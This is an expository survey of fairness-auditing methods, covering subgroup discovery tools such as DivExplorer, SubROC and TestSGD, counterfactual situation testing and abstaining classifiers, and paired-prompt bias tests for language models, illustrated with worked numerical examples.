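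DivExplorer drops an itemset if removing one of its items changes the divergence by no more than a threshold ε. For example, removing "male" from a COMPAS itemset lowers its divergence from 0.220 to 0.211, so DivExplorer drops the longer itemset at ε = 0.02. With this threshold and a minimum support of 5%, *How Divergent Is Your Data?* (Pastor, Gavgavian and colleagues, 2021) reduced the COMPAS list from 313 itemsets to 51. On Adult, with the same minimum support and ε = 0.05, pruning reduced the list from 4,534 itemsets to 40.

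The Adult results illustrate the repetition this removes. In these results, a false positive is a person the model wrongly predicts to have a high income.

| Rank | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capital gains, married, professional, white (0.469) | Married, professional (0.434) |
| 2 | No capital gains or losses, married, professional (0.462) | Professional, husband (0.423) |
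| 3 | No capital losses, married, professional, white (0.458) | Bachelor's degree, married (0.413) |

The pruned list is much easier to read, but its top two entries still describe mostly the same people, because anyone recorded as a husband is also married. Pruning compares an itemset only with shorter versions of itself, so it misses near-duplicates in which one item replaces another.

Pruning can also hide a large increase in divergence that builds up in small steps. Suppose an itemset has a divergence of 0.10, and adding three items one at a time raises it to 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22. At ε = 0.05, the program may drop all three longer itemsets because each differs from the one before by only 0.04. The analyst then sees the group with a divergence of 0.10 but not the smaller group with 0.22.

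Pastor and colleagues also tested whether DivExplorer's output helps people find a known problem. They changed the outcome of everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge to "reoffended" in COMPAS data, trained a model on the altered data, and asked 35 computer science students to pick the five itemsets most affected by errors. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the planted group or one of its two items, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of the model's predictions. Most students with Slice Finder's output found only part of the group, because its default settings had again ended the search early. With four groups of about nine students each, the study is too small for a precise comparison. The task was also easier than judging a list of real errors, because students only had to pick out one strong planted error.

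### High divergence without unequal treatment

Divergence compares a subgroup with everyone in the dataset. A discriminatory itemset compares protected and unprotected people within one context, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a bank, which refuses 20% of all applicants:

| Context | Women refused | Men refused | Divergence of the women | Risk difference |
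|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Large savings | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Everyone else | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 | −0.10 | 0 |

Women with a recent default have by far the highest divergence, but the bank treats men with a recent default in the same way. Women with large savings have a divergence of zero, although the bank refuses a fifth of them and none of the comparable men. An analyst who reads only the top of the list would therefore investigate the women with a recent default and miss the women with large savings.

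DivExplorer uses the reassuring term "corrective" for an item that brings an itemset's divergence closer to zero when added. The divergence of all applicants with large savings is −0.10, and adding "woman" brings it to zero, so "woman" counts as a corrective item.

The same thing happens in the COMPAS results. Among people with no prior offences and less than a week in jail, the false positive rate was 4.4%. Among the African-Americans in that group it was 8.5%, close to the overall 8.8%, so Pastor and colleagues list being African-American as one of the top corrective items. But 8.5% is almost twice the rate for the whole group, which is the important fact for someone looking for discrimination.

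An analyst can recover the comparison from DivExplorer's output by subtracting the divergence of the context B from that of the protected people in it, A and B together. If w is the protected group's share of the context, then

Δ(A, B) − Δ(B) = p₁ − p = (1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)

For the savers, the result is 0.10, and dividing it by 1 − 0.5 gives the risk difference of 0.20. Ranking by risk difference instead of divergence would put the savers first. The analyst would still need to choose contexts that include the resolving attributes.

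The 2023 paper *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* estimates what each protected person's result would be if, given the other attributes, results did not depend on protected status. It then searches for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from these estimates, and checks that subgroup's score with a permutation test.

Each attribute in such a scan can take any non-empty set of values, such as "used car or furniture", so six attributes with four values each give 15⁶, or about 11 million, possible subgroups. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes how an existing method called Bias Scan avoids checking them all. It finds the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next attribute, and continues until no change improves the score. Because this search can stop at a subgroup even when a different one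 scores higher, Bias Scan repeats it from random starting points. More restarts lower the risk of missing the highest-scoring subgroup but do not remove it.

### Closed itemsets, maximal itemsets and hierarchies

Other ways of shortening a list depend on which people the itemsets cover. An itemset is closed if adding any item would lose at least one person. It is maximal if adding any item would take it below the minimum support. Of the 36 loan applicants in the earlier example, 12 rented, wanted a used car and had moved recently, and everyone else met just one of the three conditions. With a minimum support of 12 people, there are seven frequent itemsets: three single items, three pairs and the set of three. The pairs cover the same 12 people as the set of three, so only four itemsets are closed. Only the set of three is maximal.

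Keeping only the closed itemsets loses no counts, because every dropped itemset covers exactly the same people as a longer one on the list. However, the program keeps the longest description of each group. A reader who sees three conditions can't tell whether two of them would have identified the same people, and may assume that all three matter. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) warns against this mistake in a study of language-model errors. SliceLine, a program that searches for subgroups with many errors, found a pair of conditions with an error rate of 88%, and adding a third raised it to 95%. Finding the longer combination does not show that each condition helps explain the errors.

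Maximal itemsets make a shorter list but lose more information. We can't work out the refusal rate among all 20 renters from the rate among the 12 people, so a disadvantage that affects renters generally could be missed. The method also favours groups just above the minimum support, where chance differences are largest.

A hierarchy shortens the list by merging values into broader categories, so nurses and doctors become health workers, and health workers and teachers become professionals. One rule about health workers can then replace separate rules about nurses and doctors, and may cover enough people to meet the minimum support when neither narrower rule does. An ontology is a more general version that defines concepts and the relations between them, so one value can belong to several broader categories.

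Merging groups can also hide a larger divergence in one of them. Pastor and colleagues point out that a group's divergence is a weighted average of the divergences of its parts, so some part is always at least as far from the overall rate as the group itself. When they split "more than three prior offences" in COMPAS into two ranges, the divergence was greater for people with more than seven.

For risk differences, merging values can create a disparity as well as hide one. At the invented college with two majors, a hierarchy that merged computer science and electrical engineering into "engineering" would bring back the misleading gap between women and men. Analysts should therefore merge the values of a resolving attribute only if the differences between them don't affect the decision.

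### Short lists and the descriptions they leave out

Proença and colleagues use description length to choose an ordered list of subgroups that don't overlap. Finding the best possible list would take too long on most datasets, so their program adds the best single subgroup, sets aside the people it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. On 54 datasets, it did better than earlier methods on the quality and length of the lists and on how well they described new data.

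What each entry means depends on the entries before it. In one example, the program describes 101 zoo animals with five entries. The last is "no feathers", and all 41 animals it covers are mammals, but only because the earlier entries have already removed the fish, insects, reptiles and other featherless non-mammals. Only about half of all 81 animals without feathers are mammals, so the last entry would be false if a report quoted it without the other four.

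Removing overlap can also hide a second valid description of the same people. Suppose 36 women both rent their homes and work part-time, and a bank refuses 30 of them. It also refuses two women who only rent and accepts two who only work part-time. The refusal rate is 32 of 38 among renters and 30 of 38 among part-time workers, so a list ordered by refusal rate starts with renting. Once the renters are removed, only two part-time workers remain, both accepted, so part-time work never appears on the list. If the bank had made the opposite decision for each of the four women who fit only one description, the list would have included part-time work instead of renting.

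The two descriptions could lead to different legal arguments. For example, the bank may have a policy on part-time income but none on renting, and an investigator given a list that mentions only renting would be less likely to find that policy. A program could reduce this risk by showing, next to each reported subgroup, any other itemsets that cover nearly the same people. The list would be longer, but an analyst could read these itemsets as alternative descriptions of one finding.

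### Searching only for the worst subgroups

A program can also search for a fixed number of subgroups, such as the five with the highest scores. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the score that any longer version of an itemset could reach. If the limit is below the fifth-best score found so far, the program can skip the longer versions without losing a result. In one search of census data, this cut the running time from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. On the smallest datasets, calculating the limits sometimes took more time than it saved.

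SubROC scores how badly a model ranks people within a subgroup. The main measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Siegl and colleagues ran a basic search on the Adult dataset, then a full one that favours large, balanced groups. The full search also subtracts from each itemset's score the best score of any shorter version of it. They tested the findings on a separate quarter of the records.

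| Result on Adult | Basic search | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the top five subgroups | 27 people | 6,492 people |
| Average shortfall in ROC AUC | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Significant on separate data | 0 of 5 | 77 of 100 |
| Average overlap within the top five | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The basic search found extreme results in groups close to the minimum size of 20, and none of these results held up. The full version's findings were far more reliable, but its top subgroups covered on average more than half of the records searched, and the model performed only slightly worse on them. These subgroups also overlapped more than the basic search's, despite the penalty for repeating a shorter itemset. Overlap is the number of people two subgroups share, divided by the number who belong to either.

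To test whether SubROC could find a small group, the researchers reversed the model's ranking for 54 people in the Adult dataset. The full version of SubROC ranked this group first when it used ROC AUC, but failed to find it with either of two other measures. Because the test used a single planted group with a severe error, it mainly shows how much the choice of measure matters.

In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) search for only one subgroup. They compare two sets of people, such as accepted and refused applicants, and look for the combination of protected attributes whose share differs most between them. An optimisation program chooses what to include in the combination and rules out many alternatives without checking each one. In tests on ten US census datasets with up to five billion possible subgroups, the search nearly always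 found the best answer within ten minutes. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers this search and can also check any subgroup the analyst names.

In a later paper, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that this search picks the subgroup with the largest value of

share of all people × |divergence|

A group with 1% of the applicants and a divergence of 0.60 scores 0.006, while a group with 40% and a divergence of 0.02 scores 0.008. The search would report the second group, even though the first is far more disadvantaged. This suits a regulator who wants to know where the most people are affected, but it is a poor way to find small groups with a large disadvantage.

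The 2025 paper also proves that the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, although the number of subgroups grows exponentially. The guarantee is still loose for moderate samples. With 14 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people on each side, the true maximum could exceed the measured one by up to 0.16, at 90% confidence. In the experiments, the measured maximum stabilised quickly as samples grew. But the subgroup with the highest score may still change from sample to sample, because several subgroups may have almost the same score.

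### TestSGD and the effect of the support threshold

Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, test neural networks by mining rules that define groups by combinations of protected attributes. A rule can allow a range of ages or a set of values, such as "Asian or Black", and each group must include at least 5% of the training records. The program compares the model's predictions for the group with its predictions for everyone else. It creates more cases by slightly changing the unprotected attributes in existing records, and stops when the margin of error is at most five percentage points.

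TestSGD found large gaps between groups in some of the eight models it was tested on. A model trained on COMPAS predicted a high risk for 20.7% of men over 40 who were Hispanic or of "other" race, and for 83.1% of everyone else. The next two results for this model were narrower versions of the same group, because TestSGD ranks its findings but does not prune them.

The support threshold had a striking effect on a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam:

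| Minimum support | Group with the largest gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Black men | 16.3 points |
| 5% | Asian or Black men | 15.0 points |
| 10% | Asian or white men | 1.0 point |

Doubling the threshold from 5% to 10% removes a 15-point gap from the results, even though the model is the same. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what threshold is reasonable. Until they do, an analyst can run the search at several thresholds and report all the results.

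The threshold also applies only to the group, not to the people outside it. In a bank marketing dataset, the largest gap was between clients aged 10 to 89 and those aged 90 or over. Few clients are that old, so the program must have created most of its comparison cases by altering a few records. The margin of error therefore describes how the model treats variations on those few people, not how it would treat older clients in general.

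Like divergence, the gap does not account for whether the people compared are otherwise similar, and Zhang and Wang leave it to experts to judge whether it amounts to discrimination. They also retrained the models on extra cases to reduce the gaps. For COMPAS, the gap fell from 62.4 points to 4.2, with almost no loss of accuracy. It fell because the rate of high-risk predictions for the older Hispanic and "other" men rose from 20.7% to 80.9%. The rate for everyone else, who had been at a disadvantage, hardly changed, so the retraining did not help them.

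### Small groups and correlated attributes

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses a decision tree to divide people into non-overlapping groups. For each attribute, the program sorts people by its value and keeps a running total of the differences between the model's errors and their average. If the errors are unrelated to the attribute, the total stays near zero. A long rise or fall suggests that the model treats people differently above and below some value, and the program splits the group at that value. Like the neighbour comparison, this method needs no preset ranges for age or income.

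In simulations with 500 people divided into two equal groups, the method detected a moderate difference in errors 94% of the time and raised a false alarm in 3% of datasets with no difference. SliceLine found nothing with its default settings. With more sensitive settings, it detected the difference 34% of the time and raised false alarms in 26% of datasets.

FairTree was less reliable with small groups. In another simulation of 500 people, it detected a difference 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50. It also did not always identify the right attribute when attributes were correlated. Debelak simulated an essay-scoring model that marked down one topic, which girls and boys chose at different rates. FairTree detected a problem in every simulation, but correctly identified the topic in only 66% of them. This kind of mistake is hard to notice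 in a tree because it shows one attribute at each split and leaves out the close competitors.

An audit may report no disparity because it included too few people to detect one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined this problem in *KAISEN*, using synthetic patient records for 16 diseases and groups chosen in advance. The size of the gap between groups predicted only roughly how often it was statistically significant, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect for that attribute. A subgroup search could report this smallest detectable gap next to each group where it finds no disparity, so that readers can tell equal treatment from a lack of data.

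## Counterfactual comparisons and rules checked by neighbours, 2023–2026

A program's results depend on which people count as comparable, however well it ranks and prunes subgroups. A neighbour comparison matches a woman with men who have similar salaries and savings. If being a woman has lowered her salary, those men earn less than she would have earned as a man. The bank may refuse all of them too, in which case the comparison shows no sign of discrimination.

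### The objection to holding everything else equal

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raised a general objection to the way courts and social scientists detect discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Many tests for discrimination similarly change a person's race, hold everything else equal and check whether the outcome changes. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this reduces race to skin colour and other outward signs. Race also affects where people live, how they are educated and what they earn, so on this view the idea of a white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same person makes no sense.

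The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin had proposed avoiding part of this problem by studying the decision-maker instead. The analyst imagines changing only the race that a police officer perceives during a traffic stop, and treats everything before the officer perceives it as given. The officer is then held responsible only for that encounter, not for the country's history. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this definition excludes any way in which race made the drivers different before the officer met them.

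The choice of moment also determines which attributes an analyst may hold equal. In a case about the sheriff's office in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert for the US government analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge found the analysis unsatisfactory, partly because it did not account for drivers' behaviour towards the officers. But how an officer treats a driver can affect that behaviour, and prejudice can affect how the officer records it. Holding behaviour equal could therefore hide the discrimination the analyst is looking for. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a dispute over which attributes to hold equal is a dispute over which grounds for a decision are fair.

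Kohler-Hausmann does not reject paired testers. She thinks their results are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the tests isolate an effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) later questioned the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with direct discrimination, or disparate treatment.

### When the unequal attribute is still a fair reason

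Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the choice with a university that grants tenure according to the number of papers a researcher has published. It turns down Clara, a mother, and Mike, who have 12 papers each, but gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Clara has no complaint if she is compared with Mike. But research shows that parenthood reduces mothers' output more than fathers'. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by six papers, she should be compared with Vincent, and her complaint looks much stronger.

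Mike is an "all else equal" comparator, and Vincent is a comparator "with the appropriate adjustments being made". Álvarez and Ruggieri don't regard either as simply right. Comparison with Mike can uncover direct discrimination and may be the only practical option. Comparison with Vincent takes account of earlier disadvantage, but someone has to estimate how many papers were lost because of it.

Even if an attribute reflects past disadvantage, a decision-maker may have a good reason to use it. A woman repays a loan from her actual salary, not the one she would have had as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that a bank could successfully defend its use of income and account balance in court, and that careless lending could bankrupt borrowers. Equal salaries don't make two people's circumstances equal, as Kohler-Hausmann's objection shows, but it doesn't follow that the bank must ignore their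 salaries.

### Finding neighbours for a person who does not exist

Alvarez and Ruggieri introduced counterfactual situation testing in 2023 to put the adjusted comparison into practice. It keeps most of the 2011 neighbour method but changes where the program looks for unprotected neighbours. It needs a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. For a woman who applied for a loan, the program computes a male counterfactual in three steps.

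1. Abduction: it works out what the equations leave unexplained about her, such as a salary above what they predict for a woman.
2. Action: it changes her sex to male in the equations.
3. Prediction: it recalculates her salary and balance, keeping the unexplained part the same.

The program then finds the k women most similar to the real applicant and the k men most similar to her counterfactual. It compares the two groups' refusal rates as the 2011 method does, with a threshold and a confidence interval.

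Alvarez and Ruggieri tested this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. In the simulation, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average. It lowers her account balance by 30% of the lost salary plus another $1,200 on average, or $5,700 in total. The bank ignores sex and approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance > 225,000

One woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. (The article also prints her balance as $7,048, but $7,948 fits the equations better.) Her counterfactual has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The standard method would compare her with men who earn about $35,000, while the counterfactual method would compare her with men who earn about $50,796.

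The example shows how the comparison changes, but the result would probably be the same. She scores 74,740 under the bank's formula and her counterfactual scores 120,056, so the bank would refuse both by a wide margin. It would almost certainly refuse the men near the counterfactual too.

The methods disagree about women closer to the cut-off. For example, a woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a score of 215,000. Men with the same figures are also refused, so the standard method finds no discrimination. The average adjustments give her male counterfactual a salary of $105,000 and a balance of $30,700, for a score of 258,500. Men with those figures get loans, so the counterfactual method flags her.

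### What 288 flagged women are evidence of

The simulated bank approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. (The article gives 13.5% and 40%, but these are shares of all applicants, since they add up to the overall approval rate of 53.5%.) With a threshold of zero, so that any positive difference counted, the two methods flagged these numbers of women:

| Neighbours on each side (k) | Standard method | Counterfactual method |
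|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) |
| 50 | 84 (5%) | 342 (20%) |
| 250 | 204 (11.9%) | 534 (31.2%) |

At k = 15, the counterfactual method flagged 288 women, including all 55 found by the standard method. The difference was statistically significant for 272 of the 288 and for 44 of the 55. Among women flagged only by the counterfactual method, the average refusal rate was 92% for their female neighbours, 99% for men similar to the flagged women and 5% for men similar to the women's counterfactuals.

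This bank gives the same answer to any woman and man with the same salary and balance, so the standard method would flag nobody if every match were exact. It found 55 women who seemed to suffer discrimination because some neighbours fall on different sides of the cut-off. When Alvarez and Ruggieri searched for women whom the bank seemed to favour, the standard method found almost as many, 45 at k = 15, while the counterfactual method found none.

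The larger count does not mean that the counterfactual method is more accurate in general. The method recovered a disadvantage that the researchers had built into the salaries, using a causal model they knew to be right. With real applicants, an analyst has to assume or estimate the size of the disadvantage. In the simulation, the average penalties lower a woman's score by 43,500 points. If an analyst believed the salary penalty was $7,500 instead of $15,000, the estimated reduction would be 24,750 points. A woman with a score of 190,000 would then have a counterfactual score below the cut-off instead of above it.

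The result also depends on whether salary is a legitimate reason for refusal. Path-specific methods, discussed in an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), let an analyst accept some effects of a protected attribute as fair and not others. Suppose an analyst accepts salary as a resolving attribute but considers the separate penalty on women's balances unfair. The male counterfactual of the woman with a $90,000 salary and $25,000 in savings would have the same salary and only $1,200 more in savings. His score would be 221,000, so the bank would refuse him as well. She therefore counts as a possible victim only if the analyst does not accept salary as a legitimate reason for refusal.

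Alvarez and Ruggieri think the people involved in a case should agree on the causal model with help from experts, though agreement does not make the model correct. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables at once. They admit that this is difficult to test and that several models may fit the same data. They also concede that testing for indirect discrimination in an area already known to be unequal can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They regard the flagged cases as prima facie evidence, which a bank can answer by justifying its criteria.

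### Flagging a model that passes counterfactual fairness

In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a simpler test, called counterfactual fairness. A model passes for a person if it makes the same decision about that person and their counterfactual. In the simulated data, the bank refused 376 women whose counterfactuals it would have accepted. To compare this test with their own, Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman to her group of female neighbours and her counterfactual to the matching group of male neighbours. At k = 15, the neighbour comparison then flagged those 376 women and 44 others, 420 in total.

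These 44 women had all received loans, and their counterfactuals would have too. The program flagged them because the bank had refused many women like them. For one of them, it had refused 12 of the 16 people in the women's group and nobody in the men's group. This can happen when a woman is just above the cut-off of 225,000 and her counterfactual is far above it. If a woman scored 226,000, her male counterfactual would score 269,500 on average. Many of her neighbours would then be below the cut-off, while almost all of his neighbours would be above it.

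The comparison measures how a model treats people similar to each of the two profiles, which can reveal a pattern that a single pair would miss. But it would be odd to call a woman who got her loan a victim of the bank's decision. The 2011 method avoided this problem by labelling only people who had been refused.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. For one refused woman, all 16 people in the women's group were refused. In the men's group, her computed counterfactual was accepted, but the 15 real men near it were refused. Her case fails the test of counterfactual fairness, but the difference of 0.06 between the two groups' refusal rates is not statistically significant.

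### Multiple and intersectional discrimination

In the 2025 article, Alvarez and Ruggieri extended the method to people with more than one protected attribute. By their definition, a non-white woman suffers multiple discrimination if the program flags her in two separate tests, one for race and one for sex. She suffers intersectional discrimination if it flags her in a single test that treats non-white women as the protected group and everyone else as unprotected. They write that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination.

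The researchers used survey records giving the race, sex, undergraduate grade average and admission test score of 21,790 applicants to US law schools. They invented the admission rule, so the results are not evidence about a real law school. The rule adds 60% of the grade average to 40% of the test score and admits the 505 people who score above 20.8, a cut-off based on Yale's median entrant. The published shares imply that it admits about 1.8% of women and 2.7% of men, 1.2% of non-white and 2.6% of white applicants, and 0.7% of non-white women.

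The program flagged these numbers of applicants:

| Test | Standard, k = 15 | Counterfactual, k = 15 | Standard, k = 250 | Counterfactual, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 33 | 256 | 78 | 503 |
| Sex alone | 77 | 78 | 484 | 493 |
| Multiple | 5 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Intersectional | 14 | 130 | 29 | 199 |

Adjusting for race increases the count almost eightfold at k = 15, while adjusting for sex hardly changes it. The difference comes from the causal model, in which Álvarez and Ruggieri estimated that being non-white lowers the grade average by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64 points. Being a woman raises the average by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. Under the admission rule, non-white applicants lose about 2 points and women less than 0.2, so a woman's counterfactual profile is almost the same as her actual one.

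This also explains most of the gap between 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. The 130 include all eight. For the other 122 women, the average refusal rates in the three tests were:

| Test | Protected neighbours refused | Unprotected neighbours refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Both combined | 93% | 1% |

Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a test for multiple discrimination fails to capture intersectional discrimination, as legal scholars had feared. In their results, a non-white woman who has to prove race and sex discrimination separately will usually fail on sex. They note that lawyers advise such clients to rely on the dominant ground.

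The experiment is weaker evidence of a disadvantage specific to non-white women. About 92% of the intersectional test's comparison group is white, so the test is close to a comparison by race. If race lowered scores and sex had no effect, the test would still flag many non-white women, and a requirement to find discrimination on both grounds would exclude most of those women. To find a disadvantage specific to the combination, an analyst would have to check whether non-white women fare worse than expected from the separate effects of race and sex.

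### A classifier that withholds suspect predictions

The methods described so far look for discrimination after someone has made the decisions. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses rules and neighbours while a model is in operation. Its system, IFAC, can withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person, along with the reasons.

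The researchers train an ordinary classifier on 40% of the data, use 30% to set up the checks and keep 30% for testing. IFAC then handles each new prediction in three stages.

1. It checks whether the person belongs to a suspect subgroup. To find these subgroups, the program mines rules from the classifier's predictions, separately for each protected group and combination of groups. It keeps a rule for an unfavourable prediction if the classifier makes that prediction for at least 85% of the protected people in a context but for fewer than half of the others. The risk difference is therefore more than 35 points. The rule must also have a support of at least 1% and a p-value below 0.01.
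2. If the person belongs to a suspect subgroup, the program compares the recorded outcomes of the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, with those of the ten most similar people outside it. The prediction fails if the rates of favourable outcomes differ by more than 0.3.
3. It considers the probability that the classifier assigned to its own prediction, and chooses an action:

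| Result of the fairness checks | Classifier is confident | Classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Keep the prediction | Withhold it |
| Failed | Withhold it | Reverse it |

The system also looks for predictions that unfairly favour the reference group, using rules about white men with a predicted high income.

The user sets the share of cases the system must answer and the largest share of withheld cases that may be withheld for unfairness. Suppose 120 of 1,000 predictions fail the fairness checks and the system must answer 80% of cases, so it can withhold 200. If all 200 may be withheld for unfairness, the system withholds the 120 unfair predictions and the 80 least certain of the rest. If only a quarter may be, it withholds the 50 unfair predictions with the highest confidence, reverses the other 70, and withholds 150 uncertain predictions.

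In one example, the classifier predicts with 74% probability that a woman in her sixties who works in sales has a low income. It predicted this for 90% of women of her age in sales, but for only 40% of the others. Two-thirds of the white men most similar to her had a high income, compared with none of the similar people who were not white men. Because the classifier was fairly confident, IFAC withholds the prediction.

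A reviewer can also use the neighbours to see when the suspicion is mistaken. IFAC withheld low-income predictions for two black women in their thirties who worked in management. It did so based on the same rule, so the rule alone could not distinguish between them. Many of the white men similar to the first woman were better educated and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let her prediction stand. The white men similar to the second woman had the same education and hours as she did, so a reviewer might overrule hers.

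### How well the classifier worked

Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on census records of income, from one of the datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, and on criminal cases from Wisconsin. They compared it with the original classifier and with a standard system that withholds only uncertain predictions. Both abstaining systems had to answer about 80% of cases. For a random forest on the income data, the results were:

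| Result | Original classifier | Withholds uncertain predictions | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| High earners wrongly predicted to have a low income: white men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| The same error: black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Gap between the best and worst of six groups | 27 points | 40 points | 20 points |

Withholding only uncertain predictions made the classifier more accurate overall but less equal between groups. It removed many errors for white men, while the error rate for black women rose. IFAC was somewhat less accurate but narrowed the gap between groups.

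Part of that narrowing came from more errors for white men. With XGBoost, another type of classifier, the error rate for black women stayed at 62% under IFAC, while the rate for white men rose from 29% to 33%. The figures for black women are imprecise, with a margin of about 11 points in several tests.

These error rates cover only the cases the systems answered. Nobody reviewed the withheld cases, so the experiment can't show whether people would make fairer decisions about them. Lenders and colleagues suggest user studies as a next step. The income data pose a further difficulty because the classifier doesn't decide a person's income. If a woman really has a low income, a low-income prediction is correct even when similar white men earn more. Reversing that prediction makes the predictions more equal but doesn't change her pay.

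In the Wisconsin data, the model predicted whether defendants would avoid reoffending. IFAC reduced the largest racial gap in wrongly predicted reoffending from 14 to 10 points with a random forest, but did not reduce it with XGBoost. Lenders and colleagues attribute this to the strict threshold for the neighbour check. When they lowered it from 0.3 to zero, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups. But by their account, this setting counts everyone in a suspect subgroup as unfairly treated, regardless of the neighbour comparison. The best result on this dataset therefore came from the rules, and the neighbour comparisons only provided information for a reviewer.

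### Changing the protected attribute and running the model again

An auditor with access to a model can change "woman" to "man" in a record and run the model again, rather than search for a similar man. In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran call this procedure "situation testing", although it involves no neighbours. They remove every training record whose prediction changes, then retrain the model on the rest.

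They tried this on ten datasets with five types of classifier, alone and after six methods of balancing the data with artificial records. Used alone, the procedure consistently made favourable predictions and errors more equal between groups, but the models predicted less well. It could also discard a lot of data, removing 22% of the COMPAS records in a test with logistic regression and two protected attributes, and 47% when one of the balancing methods was applied first.

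A change in the prediction shows that the model uses the protected attribute, but not that the outcome in that record is wrong. A model may still discriminate if the prediction does not change. The simulated bank ignores sex, so changing an applicant's sex would not alter any decision, yet the approval rates for women and men differ by more than 20 points.

### Paired prompts for language models

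Language models are well suited to paired tests, because an auditor can send the same request thousands of times with one detail changed. *Qistas* (2026) sets out a protocol in which two prompts differ only in one marked value, such as a person's group, and the auditor compares the quality, depth and tone of the answers.

Another of its tests checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when information is missing. In an invented example, two students apply for a scholarship, one from Karbala and one from Dhi Qar in Iraq, and one of their files arrives late. The model is asked whose file was late, without enough information to tell. A second version adds a fact that settles the question, so an auditor can distinguish a model that avoids stereotypes from one that answers "cannot be determined" whatever the evidence.

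*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a neutral request, such as "Describe a successful professional", and adds one or more attributes, such as "who is an elderly Asian man". A change in sentiment or tone counts as a failure. This criterion is strict because a description of an elderly person might reasonably differ in tone from one of a professional of unknown age.

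*HInter* (2025) automatically edits texts to test several attributes at once, and checks whether each intersectional bias also appears when only one attribute changes. The law-school experiment had no such check. For example, a worse answer about a black woman may reflect race alone if the model also gives a worse answer about a black man. The combination matters when the answer changes only if both attributes change. Testing combinations also takes more work than testing single attributes.

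A biased decision can also depend on context outside the applicant's record, such as the wording of the job advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six language models act as recruiters and varied this wording. Agentic wording, which emphasises qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the models' scores for women, and communal wording, which emphasises qualities such as cooperation, partly reversed this. Coded wording that hinted at excluding some groups had a much larger effect on the scores of non-white candidates. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the effect was 0.31 for women with agentic wording and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-white candidates with coded wording. When the models played job-seekers, coded wording also made the non-white characters less likely to express interest.

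An auditor who studied only the applicants' attributes would miss the advert as a cause. The six models, which include Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to paired prompts. Two identical CVs with different names can show how a model responds to a name, but not whether it penalises career breaks, which mothers take more often than fathers. To test for this penalty, an auditor would have to remove the break from the man's CV and decide how much experience to add in its place.
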